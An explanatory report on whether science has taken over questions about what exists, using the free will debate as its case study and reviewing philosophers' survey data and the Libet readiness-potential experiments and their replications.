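# Has science taken over the "what is" questions and left philosophy with value and interpretation?

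## What exactly is being claimed about science and philosophy?

People often say that scientists find out what exists and how it works, while philosophers interpret the results and ask what matters. They usually add that philosophers once speculated about matter, the heavens and the mind, but scientists took over those subjects and left philosophers with meaning and value. In this report, this view is called the division thesis.

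Will Durant gave an early and nearly complete statement of this claim in his popular history *The Story of Philosophy* (1926). "Science is analytical description, philosophy is synthetic interpretation," he wrote. On this account, a scientist takes the world apart and does not ask what any of it is worth. The philosopher tries to put it back together and asks about its meaning and value. In Durant's example, people can learn from science how to heal and how to kill, but they need wisdom to know when to do either.

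Durant soon departed from this division. He gave philosophy five fields, including metaphysics, which he described as the study of the "ultimate reality" of things, including the final nature of matter and of mind. That sounds much like a question about what exists. He also gave a different reason for calling some problems philosophical, which is that they are "not yet open to the methods of science". Better instruments could eventually move such a problem from philosophy to science, but it is much less obvious that they could do the same for a question about what a life is worth.

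### Four claims that can fail separately

The division thesis packs four claims together:

1. The existence claim: science now answers the questions about what exists.
2. The interpretation claim: interpreting the results is philosophy's work.
3. The value claim: questions of value are philosophy's work.
4. The separation claim: neither side has anything to contribute to the other's questions.

Someone could reject any one of these claims and keep others. Suppose two incompatible accounts of what exists fit the evidence in physics equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. Experiments alone could not determine which is true, so the existence claim would be in doubt, but questions of value could still belong to philosophers. Or suppose some fact about human well-being settled how people ought to live. The value claim would then be false, but nothing would follow about who finds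 out what exists.

The existence claim and the interpretation claim are hard to reconcile. To interpret a result is to say what it shows about the world beyond the data and predictions. An ontology, or account of what exists, goes beyond the data in the same way. So if interpretation is philosophers' work, it is hard to see how scientists could have settled what exists without them. A defender of the thesis has to argue that some results need no interpretation, or that interpretation starts only after scientists have finished listing what exists.

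The separation claim is the strongest of the four and the easiest to give up, since a single useful contribution from either field to the other refutes it. Durant did not hold it. He wanted people to judge their ends "in the light of all experience", which presumably includes what scientists find. *Free Will* (Maoz and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), a book in which neuroscientists and philosophers put questions to each other, starts from the idea that both fields can contribute substantively to one debate. Dropping the separation claim makes the thesis much weaker, though, because it then describes only a division of labour between fields that need each other's results.

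The phrase "philosophy's work" is also ambiguous. It might mean the work of people in philosophy departments, or work of a philosophical kind, whoever does it. On the first reading, a physicist who argues about what quantum mechanics shows about reality is a counterexample to the interpretation claim. On the second, the physicist is doing philosophy, and the claim survives only because nothing could count against it. The version worth testing is about methods, namely whether observation and experiment can settle a question or whether settling it takes argument about concepts or values.

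### Three types of question

An empirical question is one that observation or experiment could settle once people have defined its terms. Isaiah Berlin gives the example "Where is my coat?" in *The Subject Matter of Philosophy*, a 1962 article for the *Sunday Times*. The person asking may not know the answer but knows to look on the chair and in the cupboard.

A conceptual question is about what a term means, what falls under it, or what follows from it. One example is "Is a poncho a coat?" Two people can look at the same poncho, agree about its cut and cloth, and still disagree about whether it is a coat.

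A normative question is about what is good, right, deserved or worth doing. "Should I give my coat to the man shivering at the bus stop?" is normative. Measuring the temperature would help answer it, since it matters how cold the man is. Part of the dispute is whether such facts could ever settle the question by themselves.

Berlin himself sorted questions by whether the person asking knows where to look for an answer. He put empirical questions in one basket and formal questions in another, such as the cube root of 729, which anyone who knows the rules can calculate. That leaves questions like "What is a number?" and "Are you sure that all men are brothers?", which contain no pointer to a way of answering them. Berlin observed that people tend to call these questions philosophical. They include questions about words, questions about value, and some that "appear to be questions of fact".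 The last group bears on the existence claim, which implies that philosophers should have no questions of fact left.

The proviso about fixing terms matters more than it may seem. Someone counting the coats in a hallway first has to decide whether a poncho counts as a coat. People usually don't notice this step because they all decide the same way, but they disagree about what counts as free will.

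### Free will and the main positions on it

Free will is a significant kind of control over one's own actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). Philosophers agree on little beyond that, and the same encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) says that those who write about free will probably have no single concept of it.

The traditional worry starts from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. On the standard definition, given in the encyclopedia's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. The encyclopedia's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who gets up during a football match to fetch a beer. If determinism is true, the state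 of the whole world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that Ted goes to the fridge.

Determinism doesn't imply that anyone could have predicted Ted's trip to the fridge. No being inside the universe could do the computation, and even much smaller systems can be too chaotic to predict. Determinism also differs from fate. Fate would bring Ted to the fridge whatever he decided, but in a deterministic world his decision can be one of the causes of his going there.

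Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. In a version of compatibilism that goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, a person is free when nothing external stops her from doing what she wants. On this view, Ted was free to stay on the sofa if he would have stayed there had he preferred to. Hobbes's critics objected that Ted must also have been able to will differently, not only to act differently if he had willed differently.

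Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of that name, combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will, so a libertarian has to hold that determinism is false. Free will scepticism is the view that no one has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise in what philosophers call the basic sense. In this sense, a person would deserve blame just for having knowingly done wrong, and not because blaming her would do some good. Some sceptics argue from determinism. Others, as the encyclopedia's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains, argue that indeterminism would not help, because a choice that comes down to luck is not under the agent's control either.

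*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of the 1,758 who answered the question on free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. Only 2.5% called the question too unclear to answer, which is a little surprising because the three options are not answers to the same question. Compatibilism is the view that free will is possible even if determinism is true, so a philosopher could consistently accept it and believe, for some other reason, that nobody has free will.

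### Six questions about free will

The debate contains at least six questions, and they are not all of one type.

| Question | Type | Does it resist sorting? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the world deterministic? | Empirical | Yes: evidence may be unable to decide it |
| What happens in the brain before a decision? | Empirical | No |
| What would count as acting freely? | Conceptual | Yes: the answer may depend on what people can deserve |
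| Is that compatible with determinism? | Conceptual | No |
| Do we have it? | Empirical on some definitions | Yes: the type changes with the definition |
| Whom should we punish? | Normative | No, though facts bear on the answer |

Experimenters have studied the question about the brain in the laboratory. Whether free will is compatible with determinism is a different kind of question. An incompatibilist holds that no possible deterministic world contains a human-like creature with free will, and we could not tell whether that claim is true by learning whether the actual world is deterministic.

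The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism calls determinism "a contingent and empirical claim about the laws of nature", but the entry on causal determinism gives reasons to doubt that anyone can clearly decide whether it is true. One difficulty is that determinism requires laws that hold everywhere and always, and some philosophers of science, including Nancy Cartwright and Bas van Fraassen, deny that there are any. If they are right, determinism is false, and no particles had to be measured to show it. The same entry describes a world in which a few particles pop into existence without a cause once every thousand years and everything else is deterministic. Determinism is false in that world, but anyone who worried that it threatens free will would have just as much reason to worry there.

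Many philosophers define free will as the control a person needs in order to be morally responsible. On that definition, the question of what counts as acting freely, which seems as conceptual as any, cannot be answered without a normative view about what people can deserve. Other philosophers separate free will from moral responsibility. They point out that someone could believe in free will and still hold, on ethical grounds, that no one is ever morally responsible.

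The question most people care about is whether we have free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will lists it among the "purely empirical questions" that the human sciences have begun to explore. Given a definition, this may be right, but the evidence needed depends on the definition. If free will is the absence of obstacles, as Hobbes held, we could find plenty of it by watching people in a park. If it is what libertarians describe, we would need evidence of indeterminism, and of the right kind in the right place. Some philosophers, such as Galen Strawson, argue that free will is impossible for creatures like us whatever the laws are, and if he is right, no empirical investigation is needed.

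People who disagree about whether a question belongs to science or philosophy may have different questions in mind. The science writer Philip Ball has argued that those who take physics to undermine free will are making a metaphysical argument, not a scientific one. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *Philip Ball says that physics has nothing to do with free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) that he was asking "a scientific question", namely whether anything in science suggests that people can "will" themselves to behave differently. Coyne had set aside as semantics the question of what free will could be in a deterministic world. He used the term in its libertarian sense and asked whether we have that kind of free will. Ball was disputing the step from deterministic laws to the loss of free will, which depends on whether free will is compatible with determinism.

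The contributors to the book that Maoz and Sinnott-Armstrong edited mostly asked each other questions that fit the division in the table. Neuroscientists asked philosophers what freedom is and whether there can be free will in a determined universe. Philosophers asked neuroscientists about the stages of the neural processes that produce actions. But the neuroscientists also asked a philosopher whether conscious decisions cause physical actions, which seems like a question for their own experiments. The philosophers also had no ready definitions to offer. Hieronymi begins *What is a Will?* by calling the question controversial, and adds that defining the will as the capacity for choice would only spread the controversy to the word "choice".

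The last question in the table remains normative, but answering it depends partly on facts. Sceptics reject punishment based on desert alone, but many accept sanctions that keep dangerous people away from others, reform offenders or deter crime. Researchers can test whether a given sentence deters anyone, but whether deterrence justifies locking up a person who does not deserve it does not appear to be an empirical question.

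### A sample statement: Loeb on the engine and the collision

The astrophysicist Avi Loeb set out a version of the division thesis in *The Fate of Free Will* (Scientific American, 2018). He compares the universe to an engine. Scientists study the parts and learn how it works, while philosophers ask why it is built as it is and what it is for. Loeb thinks that in "territories not accessible to empirical inquiry", philosophy can build on scientific knowledge and need not defer to it. So he does not accept the separation claim, at least where philosophers borrow from scientists.

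Like Durant, Loeb counts both questions science cannot answer and questions it has not yet answered as beyond science. The engine's purpose is of the first kind, since no study of its parts would reveal it. But when Loeb explains why society needs philosophy, he says that scientific knowledge is incomplete, and his examples are what came before the Big Bang and whether humans are alone in the universe. He adds that astronomers already have the technology to search for life elsewhere. A telescope might therefore answer the second question, which makes it an empirical question that is still open.

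Free will is Loeb's example of a subject where science and philosophy may come into "irreconcilable conflict". He thinks nobody can currently establish whether free will exists, but that people may one day find out, and may find that it does not. He suggests the discovery might come from self-learning machines whose behaviour engineers can reshape by changing the underlying algorithms, much as a mechanic tunes an engine. Loeb asks whether people would be better off not knowing. He argues that without the notion of free will there would be no ethical responsibility, and that the damage to human culture could be as bad as the physical damage from a nuclear winter.

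This combines the normative question of whether people are better off not knowing with an empirical question about psychology, which is whether they would lose interest in the future if they stopped believing in free will. Loeb offers no evidence on the empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scepticism, some sceptics expect the opposite and think that morality, personal relationships and a meaningful life would all survive without the belief.

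Loeb leaves out the conceptual question. Suppose that engineers build a machine that deliberates and chooses as people do, and that they can change its choices by changing its code. To conclude from this that free will does not exist, Loeb needs a premise about what free will requires, for instance that no one is free if her choices depend on how she is built. Compatibilists reject that premise, so they could accept everything Loeb imagines about the machine and still believe in free will.

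## How have questions passed from philosophy to science?

Loeb thinks that people may one day find out whether free will exists. The best reason to agree is that many other questions have passed from philosophy to science, so this one could too. Philosophers used to ask what the heavens consist of, why stones fall and how the mind works, but people now take these questions to astronomers, physicists and psychologists.

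The best-known account of how questions pass from philosophy to science is in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell wrote that as soon as definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy and it becomes a separate science. He gave astronomy and psychology as examples. The questions that nobody can answer yet remain in philosophy as a "residue". On this account, philosophers only seem never to settle anything, because the questions they settle are then assigned to other fields.

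Russell thought this was only part of the truth. He believed that some questions would stay insoluble unless the human intellect became quite different. These included whether the universe has a purpose, and whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to human beings. He put the point more starkly in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), where he assigned all definite knowledge to science and all dogma about what lies beyond it to theology, and called philosophy the "No Man's Land" in between, which leaves philosophy with no definite knowledge.

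### What left and what stayed behind

Aristotle held that a stone falls because heavy things have a natural place at the centre of the cosmos, and that heavier things fall proportionally faster. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo described rolling a bronze ball down a grooved ramp and timing it by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel as it rolled. He found that the distance grows with the square of the time, so a ball that covers one unit in the first second has covered four after two seconds and nine after three. One speaker in Galileo's dialogue sets aside philosophers' various opinions about why falling things speed up, because he wants to know first how they speed up. Newton likewise added to his *Principia* in 1713 that he had not found the cause of gravity and would not invent hypotheses about it.

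Galileo and Newton made progress on how bodies fall partly by setting aside the question of why they fall. Einstein took up that question in 1915 with a theory in which matter curves space and time, but physicists and philosophers still argue about what space and time are.

Psychology separated from philosophy later and less completely. Kant argued in 1786 that the study of the mind could never be a proper natural science, because mathematics could not be applied to inner experience. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used subtraction to time mental processes. He gave people a mild shock on one foot and had them respond with the hand on the same side. They took about a fifteenth of a second longer when they did not know in advance which foot it would be. Donders took the difference to be the time they needed to tell left from right and to will the response. Wilhelm Wundt,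 who held a chair in philosophy, opened a psychology laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, and historians usually count psychology as a separate science from then on.

In both physics and psychology, the people who found a method also narrowed the question. Donders could time an act of will without knowing what an act of will is or whether it is free. David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), points out that psychologists have not done much to settle how the mind relates to the body, which was the big question before psychology separated from philosophy.

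The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin expected more parts of philosophy to become sciences. In his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), he compared philosophy to a sun that occasionally throws off part of itself, which cools into a planet and becomes a science. Mathematics and physics had formed this way long ago, and mathematical logic more recently. Austin hoped that a science of language would be next, though he thought plenty of philosophy would remain.

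Austin's lecture was about free will. G. E. Moore had suggested that "I could have done otherwise" might just mean "I would have done otherwise if I had chosen to", which would make the claim compatible with determinism. Austin argued against this by examining how English speakers use "if" and "can". So he hoped for a science that would take over conceptual questions like this one. This has partly happened. Chalmers counts formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, as a recent case of work moving from philosophy to science, but semanticists have not settled the dispute about what a person could have done.

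Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow went much further than Russell or Austin in *The Grand Design* (2010). They said that questions such as what the nature of reality is and whether the universe needed a creator were traditionally for philosophy, "but philosophy is dead". Their reason was that philosophers had not kept up with science, particularly physics.

The book itself is poor evidence for this claim, and what Hawking and Mlodinow announced looks more like a change in who does philosophy. They conclude that free will is an illusion because it is hard to imagine how it could operate if physical law determines what we do. That is incompatibilism, which no physicist has tested and most philosophers reject. They also argue that it is pointless to ask whether a model is real, and that we can only ask whether it agrees with observation. This is a view about what we can learn from scientific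 theories, and they defend it by argument, as a philosopher would.

### From the nerve impulse to free will

Neuroscientists came to free will gradually. *Towards an Interdisciplinary "Science of the Mind"* (Buccella, Maoz and Mudrik, 2024) describes a shift from asking how the brain works to asking what the mind is. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the main problem was how nerves carry signals and make muscles contract. Even in the nineteenth century, many people who studied the brain deliberately avoided studying the mind. The French physiologist François Magendie wanted to show the connection between the brain and the intellect, but wrote that "we do not pretend to explain the acts of the understanding".

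Franz Josef Gall, the founder of phrenology, thought that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain and that a well-developed organ changed the shape of the skull. He therefore believed he could learn about someone's character by feeling their head. Other scientists ridiculed his methods, but many of them also came to draw conclusions about the mind from facts about the brain. In 1860 the English physiologist William Carpenter used neurophysiology to argue that people perform some intellectual acts unconsciously. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that electrical activity builds up in the brain before people are aware of wanting to move, and Libet thought this was relevant to free will.

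Buccella and colleagues also searched a large database for neuroscience papers with the keywords "free will", "agency" or "consciousness", and found that the share of such papers rose roughly five-fold between 2003 and 2023. This is good evidence that neuroscientists have become more interested in these subjects, but weaker evidence that they have taken over the question of free will, since the count could include a paper about whether a coma patient is conscious. A rise in papers about a question also doesn't show that anyone has answered it.

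If neuroscientists were taking these questions away, we might expect philosophers to stop working on them, or at least to change their methods. In the 1980s Patricia Churchland called for a "paradigm shift" in which philosophers would pay more attention to neuroscience and less to the analysis of language. John Bickle, who shared her enthusiasm, founded the journal *Brain and Mind* in 2000, but it closed after four years because too few people submitted papers.

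Petrovich and Viola (2024), in *Mapping the philosophy and neuroscience nexus through citation analysis*, looked for signs in the journals that neuroscience had revolutionised philosophy. The share of philosophy papers citing any work in neuroscience was about 3% until around 2000 and reached 14.6% by 2023. The share of neuroscience papers citing philosophy rose from 0.4% to 1.5%. Neuroscience was most visible in the philosophy of mind, applied ethics and the philosophy of science, and much less visible in the core areas of analytic philosophy. Petrovich and Viola conclude that no widespread "neuro-revolution" has transformed the field. Citations can't show whether a neuroscientific result changed anyone's mind, but the figures seem better explained by philosophers reading neuroscience than by philosophy losing its subject to it.

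Buccella and colleagues do not want neuroscientists to replace philosophers, mainly because neuroscientists already rely on unstated philosophical assumptions. For example, the twentieth-century neuroscientist Charles Sherrington knew of no place in the brain where signals from matching points in the two eyes come together, so he concluded that the mind, not the brain, combines them. Sherrington was already a dualist, someone who believes that mind and body are different kinds of thing. A materialist with the same anatomical evidence would have kept looking for a physical mechanism.

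Libet is their other main example. He trusted the brain recordings over people's sense that they consciously start their own actions. Later, to leave some room for free will, he argued that people can consciously veto an urge. His evidence was that everyone has experienced doing so. But everyone has also experienced starting an action consciously, and Libet had not accepted that as evidence.

Buccella and colleagues think that philosophers can also supply distinctions that experimenters need. Philosophers distinguish picking, where a person has no reason to prefer one option, from choosing for a reason. Libet's participants only picked. When Maoz, Mudrik and others had people decide which charity should receive $1,000, they did not find the usual build-up of brain activity, although they did find it before arbitrary decisions. Maoz and Mudrik are judging the success of their own collaboration,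 but if they are right even about this one experiment, the separation claim is false. The existence claim could still be true, because the philosophers contributed a distinction and the experimenters made the discovery.

### How much do philosophers agree?

People who make the historical argument usually add that philosophers do not answer their questions on their own. Chalmers's version of this claim is precise enough to assess. He argues that philosophers as a group have not converged to any large extent on true answers to their big questions, among which he includes free will.

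Convergence, in his sense, is the increase in agreement on an answer between the start and the end of some period. He suggests one way of measuring agreement, a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means everyone agrees, and 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance. Chalmers counts only questions that were big at the start of the period. Today's big questions would be an unfair test, since people often regard a question as big because they disagree about it. He calls convergence "large" if it matches what mathematicians and natural scientists achieved on their big questions over the same period.

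Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so he cannot calculate this. He relies partly on the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which went to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, 47% of whom responded. Only one of the thirty questions had an answer that more than 80% accepted or leaned towards, which was that there is an external world we can know about. On free will, 59% favoured compatibilism, 14% libertarianism and 12% the view that there is no free will. In the 2020 survey, the figures were 59%, 19% and 11%. The later survey went to a wider group, so the rise in libertarianism may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Still, free will scepticism was no more popular after a decade in which neuroscientists published a great deal about agency and consciousness.

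Chalmers also compares David Hilbert's list of mathematical problems with Russell's list of philosophical ones. Hilbert set out 23 problems in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Russell discussed his problems in 1912, in the same book where he described philosophy as a residue. None of them has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close.

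Comparing Hilbert's problems with Russell's is a little unfair to Russell. Hilbert chose problems to guide research and was confident that mathematicians could solve them, whereas Russell was introducing beginners to problems that people had failed to solve for centuries. The comparison also supports the division thesis less than it might seem to, because mathematicians do not settle their questions by observation, so their success is not evidence that experiments are the way to answer questions.

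According to Chalmers, mathematicians and scientists have premises that are very hard to reject, which philosophers usually lack. Consider the argument that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true, because nobody could then have acted differently, and nobody deserves blame unless she could have. A compatibilist can reply that a person can deserve blame without that ability, or that she has it in the sense that matters. Some philosophers will find either reply implausible, but both are easier to defend than denying an axiom of arithmetic or an experimental result that many laboratories have repeated.

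Scientific findings do not remove this problem. Getting from a finding about the brain to a conclusion about free will requires a premise that connects them, and Chalmers thinks such premises are usually as controversial as any other philosophical claim. He says neuroscience and psychology have left the question of free will "wide open".

He grants that philosophers have discovered which combinations of views are untenable and have developed better versions of most positions. Someone who has studied the free will debate knows much more than Hobbes did about what a compatibilist has to accept. But she may not know whether compatibilism is true, and if she does, she cannot expect her colleagues to agree.

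### Is the thesis true by definition?

Suppose philosophers had proved a century ago, from premises everyone accepts, that free will is compatible with determinism. By Russell's rule, people would then have stopped calling the subject philosophy. They might have called it the science of compatibility, and we would now count the question among those science has answered. If we rename every answered question in this way, nothing philosophers could do would count against the claim that only science answers questions. The claim would be true because of how we use the word "science", not because of what scientific methods can do.

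The claim that science has taken over the "what is" questions is substantive only if "science" means particular methods. Its defenders should say that observation and experiment answered the questions that philosophers could not. They can point to some successes, such as Galileo's ramp experiments. But logic, one of Austin's examples of a new science, became a science through proof, which required no observation.

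Philosophers have also settled some questions within philosophy, without running experiments or founding a new science. Many used to think that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly believes that it is three o'clock. She has a good reason to believe it, but most people would say she doesn't know it. After Edmund Gettier published cases of roughly this kind in 1963, almost all philosophers gave up the definition.

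Chalmers accepts that Gettier succeeded in showing what knowledge is not, but he notes that when philosophers do agree, it tends to be on small questions and negative answers. A possible exception is the big question of whether all people are equal. Philosophers may have reached a consensus that they are, although they did so along with the rest of society, and no science took the question over. A defender of the existence claim could reply that the question is normative and was never about what exists. Russell claimed that all definite knowledge belongs to science, so he would have had to deny that we know whether all people are equal.

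In *The Questions Science Cannot Answer*, Mortimer Adler (1957) objected to defining philosophy by what scientists have not answered. He rejected a picture he found in William James, in which science is a well-lit city and philosophers work in its dim suburbs, speculating about problems that scientists will solve when the city expands. He also rejected the ideas that philosophers live in a distant wilderness, asking questions that nobody can ever settle, and that they float in the clouds above a world that belongs entirely to scientists. He argued that people who hold any of these views assume that whatever is not science is mere opinion.

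Adler thought that philosophers have their own knowledge and their own method for getting it. They reason from ordinary experience that everyone has and need no special data. He compared science and philosophy to two states in a federation. Just as a physician's inability to build a bridge does not show that nobody can, a scientist's inability to answer a question does not show that it has no answer.

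He also had an argument against people who deny this. Scientists cannot use their own methods to answer the question of how science and philosophy differ. So anyone who claims to know the answer, including the answer that only scientists can know anything, is claiming to know something that is not science. The argument works well against Russell's 1945 remark and the announcement that philosophy is dead, neither of which is an experimental result. It does not work against someone who only predicts that scientists will answer more questions in future, since historical evidence could support that prediction.

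Adler's positive view is harder to accept. If philosophers have a reliable method, it is strange that they disagree so much. Adler saw this problem and replied that we should not judge agreement and progress in philosophy by scientific standards, but he said a full answer would take a book. He also held that people in one discipline have no grounds for criticising solutions in another. Yet the distinction between picking and choosing gave philosophers good grounds for criticising what Libet concluded from his experiment.

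### Will the remaining questions leave too?

People have been bad at judging which questions could never pass from philosophy to science. Kant thought that the mind was the wrong kind of subject for a proper science and that better instruments would not change this, but less than a century later Donders was measuring how long decisions take. This is some reason to doubt the claim that free will could never be a scientific subject.

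But the questions that have passed from philosophy to science are a biased sample. They moved when somebody found a way to answer them, so the easier ones would tend to go first. Centuries of attempts have failed to settle the ones that remain. These may need only a better method, or they may be different in some way that will always prevent agreement. The earlier successes are consistent with either possibility.

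Chalmers accepts that the founding of new sciences partly explains why philosophers agree so little, but he doesn't think it explains enough. It accounts for why the questions still called philosophical are unsettled, but not for why free will in particular is one of them. "Why is it so hard to make progress on them?" he asked of such questions in an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine. He suspects that human minds are poorly suited to them, but admits that he hasn't fully worked out the answer.

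It seems better to consider questions about free will one at a time than to extrapolate from physics. The question of what happens in the brain before a decision has already passed to science, since nobody would try to answer it without a laboratory. The question of whether free will is compatible with determinism remains in philosophy, and it is hard to see what an experimenter would measure to answer it. If people ever agree on an answer, it will probably be because they found premises that everyone accepts and argued from them, as logicians do. They might then call the subject a science, but they would not have reached agreement by finding out more about what exists.

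It is also possible that philosophers should not agree. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two very large communities of philosophers that last for centuries. In one, almost everyone agrees about the central questions. For example, nearly all of them might be compatibilists who argue only about why compatibilism is true. In the other, philosophers defend every position they can think of, and any consensus soon collapses. Helton finds it obvious that the community that agrees is less than ideal, while the other might be flourishing.

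Helton's reaction persists even if everyone in the community thinks freely and has compelling reasons, so it does not seem to come from imagining that someone forces the members to agree. Readers who do not share the reaction still have to explain why it is so hard to imagine a huge community reaching lasting agreement on these questions through good arguments. Using today's methods more skilfully does not seem to help. For instance, when philosophers thought harder about what they wanted from a theory of truth, some of them proposed a new view, that several theories of truth are correct, which gave philosophers more to disagree about.

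Helton concludes that either a community that agrees on the central questions is defective in some way, or our methods are so crude that even an ideal community could not reach agreement, however skillfully it used them. If our methods are that crude, we live in something like a pre-scientific era of philosophy.

The intuition about the two communities is more convincing for some questions than for others. One of Helton's central questions is how we should live, and a community whose members had agreed for centuries that all people are equal would not seem worse for it. Helton claims only that agreement is a defect in some areas of philosophy. If free will is in one of those areas, the survey figures give philosophers no reason to be embarrassed or to hand the question to anyone else. If our methods are primitive, philosophers today may be in the same position with free will as Aristotle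 was with falling stones, and someone may yet find the method they lack. Nobody can say yet whether it would involve experiments like Galileo's or proofs like those that made logic a science.

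## What have experiments found about how voluntary actions begin?

Much of what neuroscientists know about how voluntary actions begin comes from studying one electrical signal, the readiness potential. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that electrical activity over the scalp builds up slowly before people make a movement without an external trigger. The build-up can begin a second or more before the movement. They took it as a sign that the brain was planning and preparing to move.

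Libet wondered when people become aware of wanting to move. He later explained that the traditional view of free will suggests a conscious wish comes before the readiness potential, or just as it starts, and then commands the brain to act (Libet, 1999). But he thought people were unlikely to be aware of such a wish half a second or more before moving.

### Libet's experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, studied six college students and reported results for five of them. Each student faced a small round screen. A spot of light moved around its edge like the second hand of a clock, but completed the circle in 2.56 seconds. The student waited for the spot to go round once, then quickly flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters told her to let the urge come by itself and not to plan when to move.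 A few seconds after each movement, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

Electrodes on her forearm showed when the muscle became active, which counted as the start of the movement. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the readiness potential. A single readiness potential is too faint to distinguish from the brain's other electrical activity, so a computer lined up 40 recordings by the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

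On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds (ms) before the muscle became active. When they said they had not planned any of their 40 movements, the readiness potential began about 550 ms before the movement, roughly 350 ms before the reported urge. When they remembered planning some of the movements, it began about a second before the movement.

Libet and colleagues also checked how accurately people could use the clock. They gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they felt each one. The students' answers were about 50 ms too early on average. If they made the same error when reporting their urges, the urge came about 150 ms before the movement, which makes the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge larger. When asked when they had moved, the students tended to give a time about 85 ms before their muscles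 became active.

The size of the gap between the readiness potential and the reported urge depends partly on how one decides when the potential begins. Libet's team judged this by eye and also calculated it from the area under the curve. In five of the series, the gap was only 87 ms when judged by eye but 334 ms when calculated. The order of the two events was more consistent. In 26 of 36 series, none of the 40 reported urges came before the average start of the readiness potential.

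Libet's team concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Their measurements more directly support a weaker claim, that some activity associated with the movement begins before the time at which people report wanting to move. Later researchers have disagreed mainly about whether that activity is a decision or the beginning of one.

### Can people still stop themselves?

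Libet thought that people could still veto a movement after the readiness potential had begun. His students had mentioned occasional urges that they did not act on. He estimated that people had little time to stop themselves. According to Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, if the urge comes 150 ms before the movement, people have about 100 ms to veto it, because nothing can stop the movement in the last 50 ms.

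In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and his colleagues tested how late people can cancel a movement. A computer monitored each person's brain activity and showed a stop signal when it detected a readiness potential. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 ms before it began, according to the meeting programme of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium (2023), a group of neuroscientists and philosophers.

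This is good evidence that a readiness potential can begin without a movement following. It is weaker evidence for Libet's veto, because the experiment didn't test whether people veto movements without a signal. The 200 ms limit falls at about the time people report the urge to move, but this doesn't show that they become aware of the urge too late to stop. The limit includes the time it takes to see the stop signal, and someone who changes her own mind has no signal to see.

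Other researchers have asked people to hold back an urge to move. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, describes an experiment in which an expert meditator noticed the urge and waited as long as possible before acting on it. The usual readiness potential came before the urge, but the movement followed up to three seconds later. Shepherd thinks the readiness potential may therefore prepare the urge and not the decision, although the experiment tested only one person, who had unusual training.

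A veto may also begin unconsciously. In a 2010 experiment by Walsh and colleagues, 14 participants sometimes decided to press a key and then stopped at the last moment. A change in brain rhythms that researchers associate with inhibition began about 12 ms before the reported time of the participants' intention to move. Lavazza argues that deciding to stop cannot be completely different from deciding to act, because brain activity precedes both.

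### Do other laboratories find the same thing?

The experiment had only five students, but other laboratories have since repeated parts of it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues statistically combined the results of almost 40 replications. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reports the main averages from that meta-analysis.

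| | Libet's experiment | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of readiness potential | about 550 ms before movement (unplanned) | 698 ms before |
| Reported urge or intention | about 200 ms before | 122 ms before |
| Reported time of moving | about 85 ms before | 13 ms after |
| Gap between readiness potential and reported urge | about 350 ms | 479 ms |

The averages in the last column come from different sets of results, so their differences don't exactly match the gap in the last row. The meta-analysis confirms the order that Libet found. But only six published studies contributed to the average gap, compared with 33 for the time of the reported intention, and results varied a lot between studies.

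In 2018, Dominik and colleagues tried to repeat Libet's whole experiment. Their participants reported the urge 105 ms later than Libet's had, and the pulse on the hand 193 ms later. The group suspected this was because, unlike Libet, they had not trained people to time the pulses. This suggests the figure of 200 ms depends partly on how experimenters teach people to use the clock.

People's reports of when they intended to move also depend on what happens after they move. William Banks and Eve Isham had people press a silent button that triggered a beep 5 to 60 ms later. The later the beep, the later people said they had intended to press. When people saw their hand on video with a 120 ms delay, they reported their intention 44 ms later on average. Lau and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb a brain area involved in planning movements. A pulse 200 ms after the movement made people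 report their intention 16 ms earlier than a sham pulse did. Events after a movement cannot change when the intention occurred, so people must be working out part of their answer afterwards.

These shifts are too small to close a gap of several hundred milliseconds, but they make it less clear what people are reporting. If people partly infer the time of the urge from the time of the movement, there may be no single moment of conscious intention to time. Triggiani and colleagues, who include Maoz and Schurger, conclude that nobody has yet found a reliable way to time a conscious intention.

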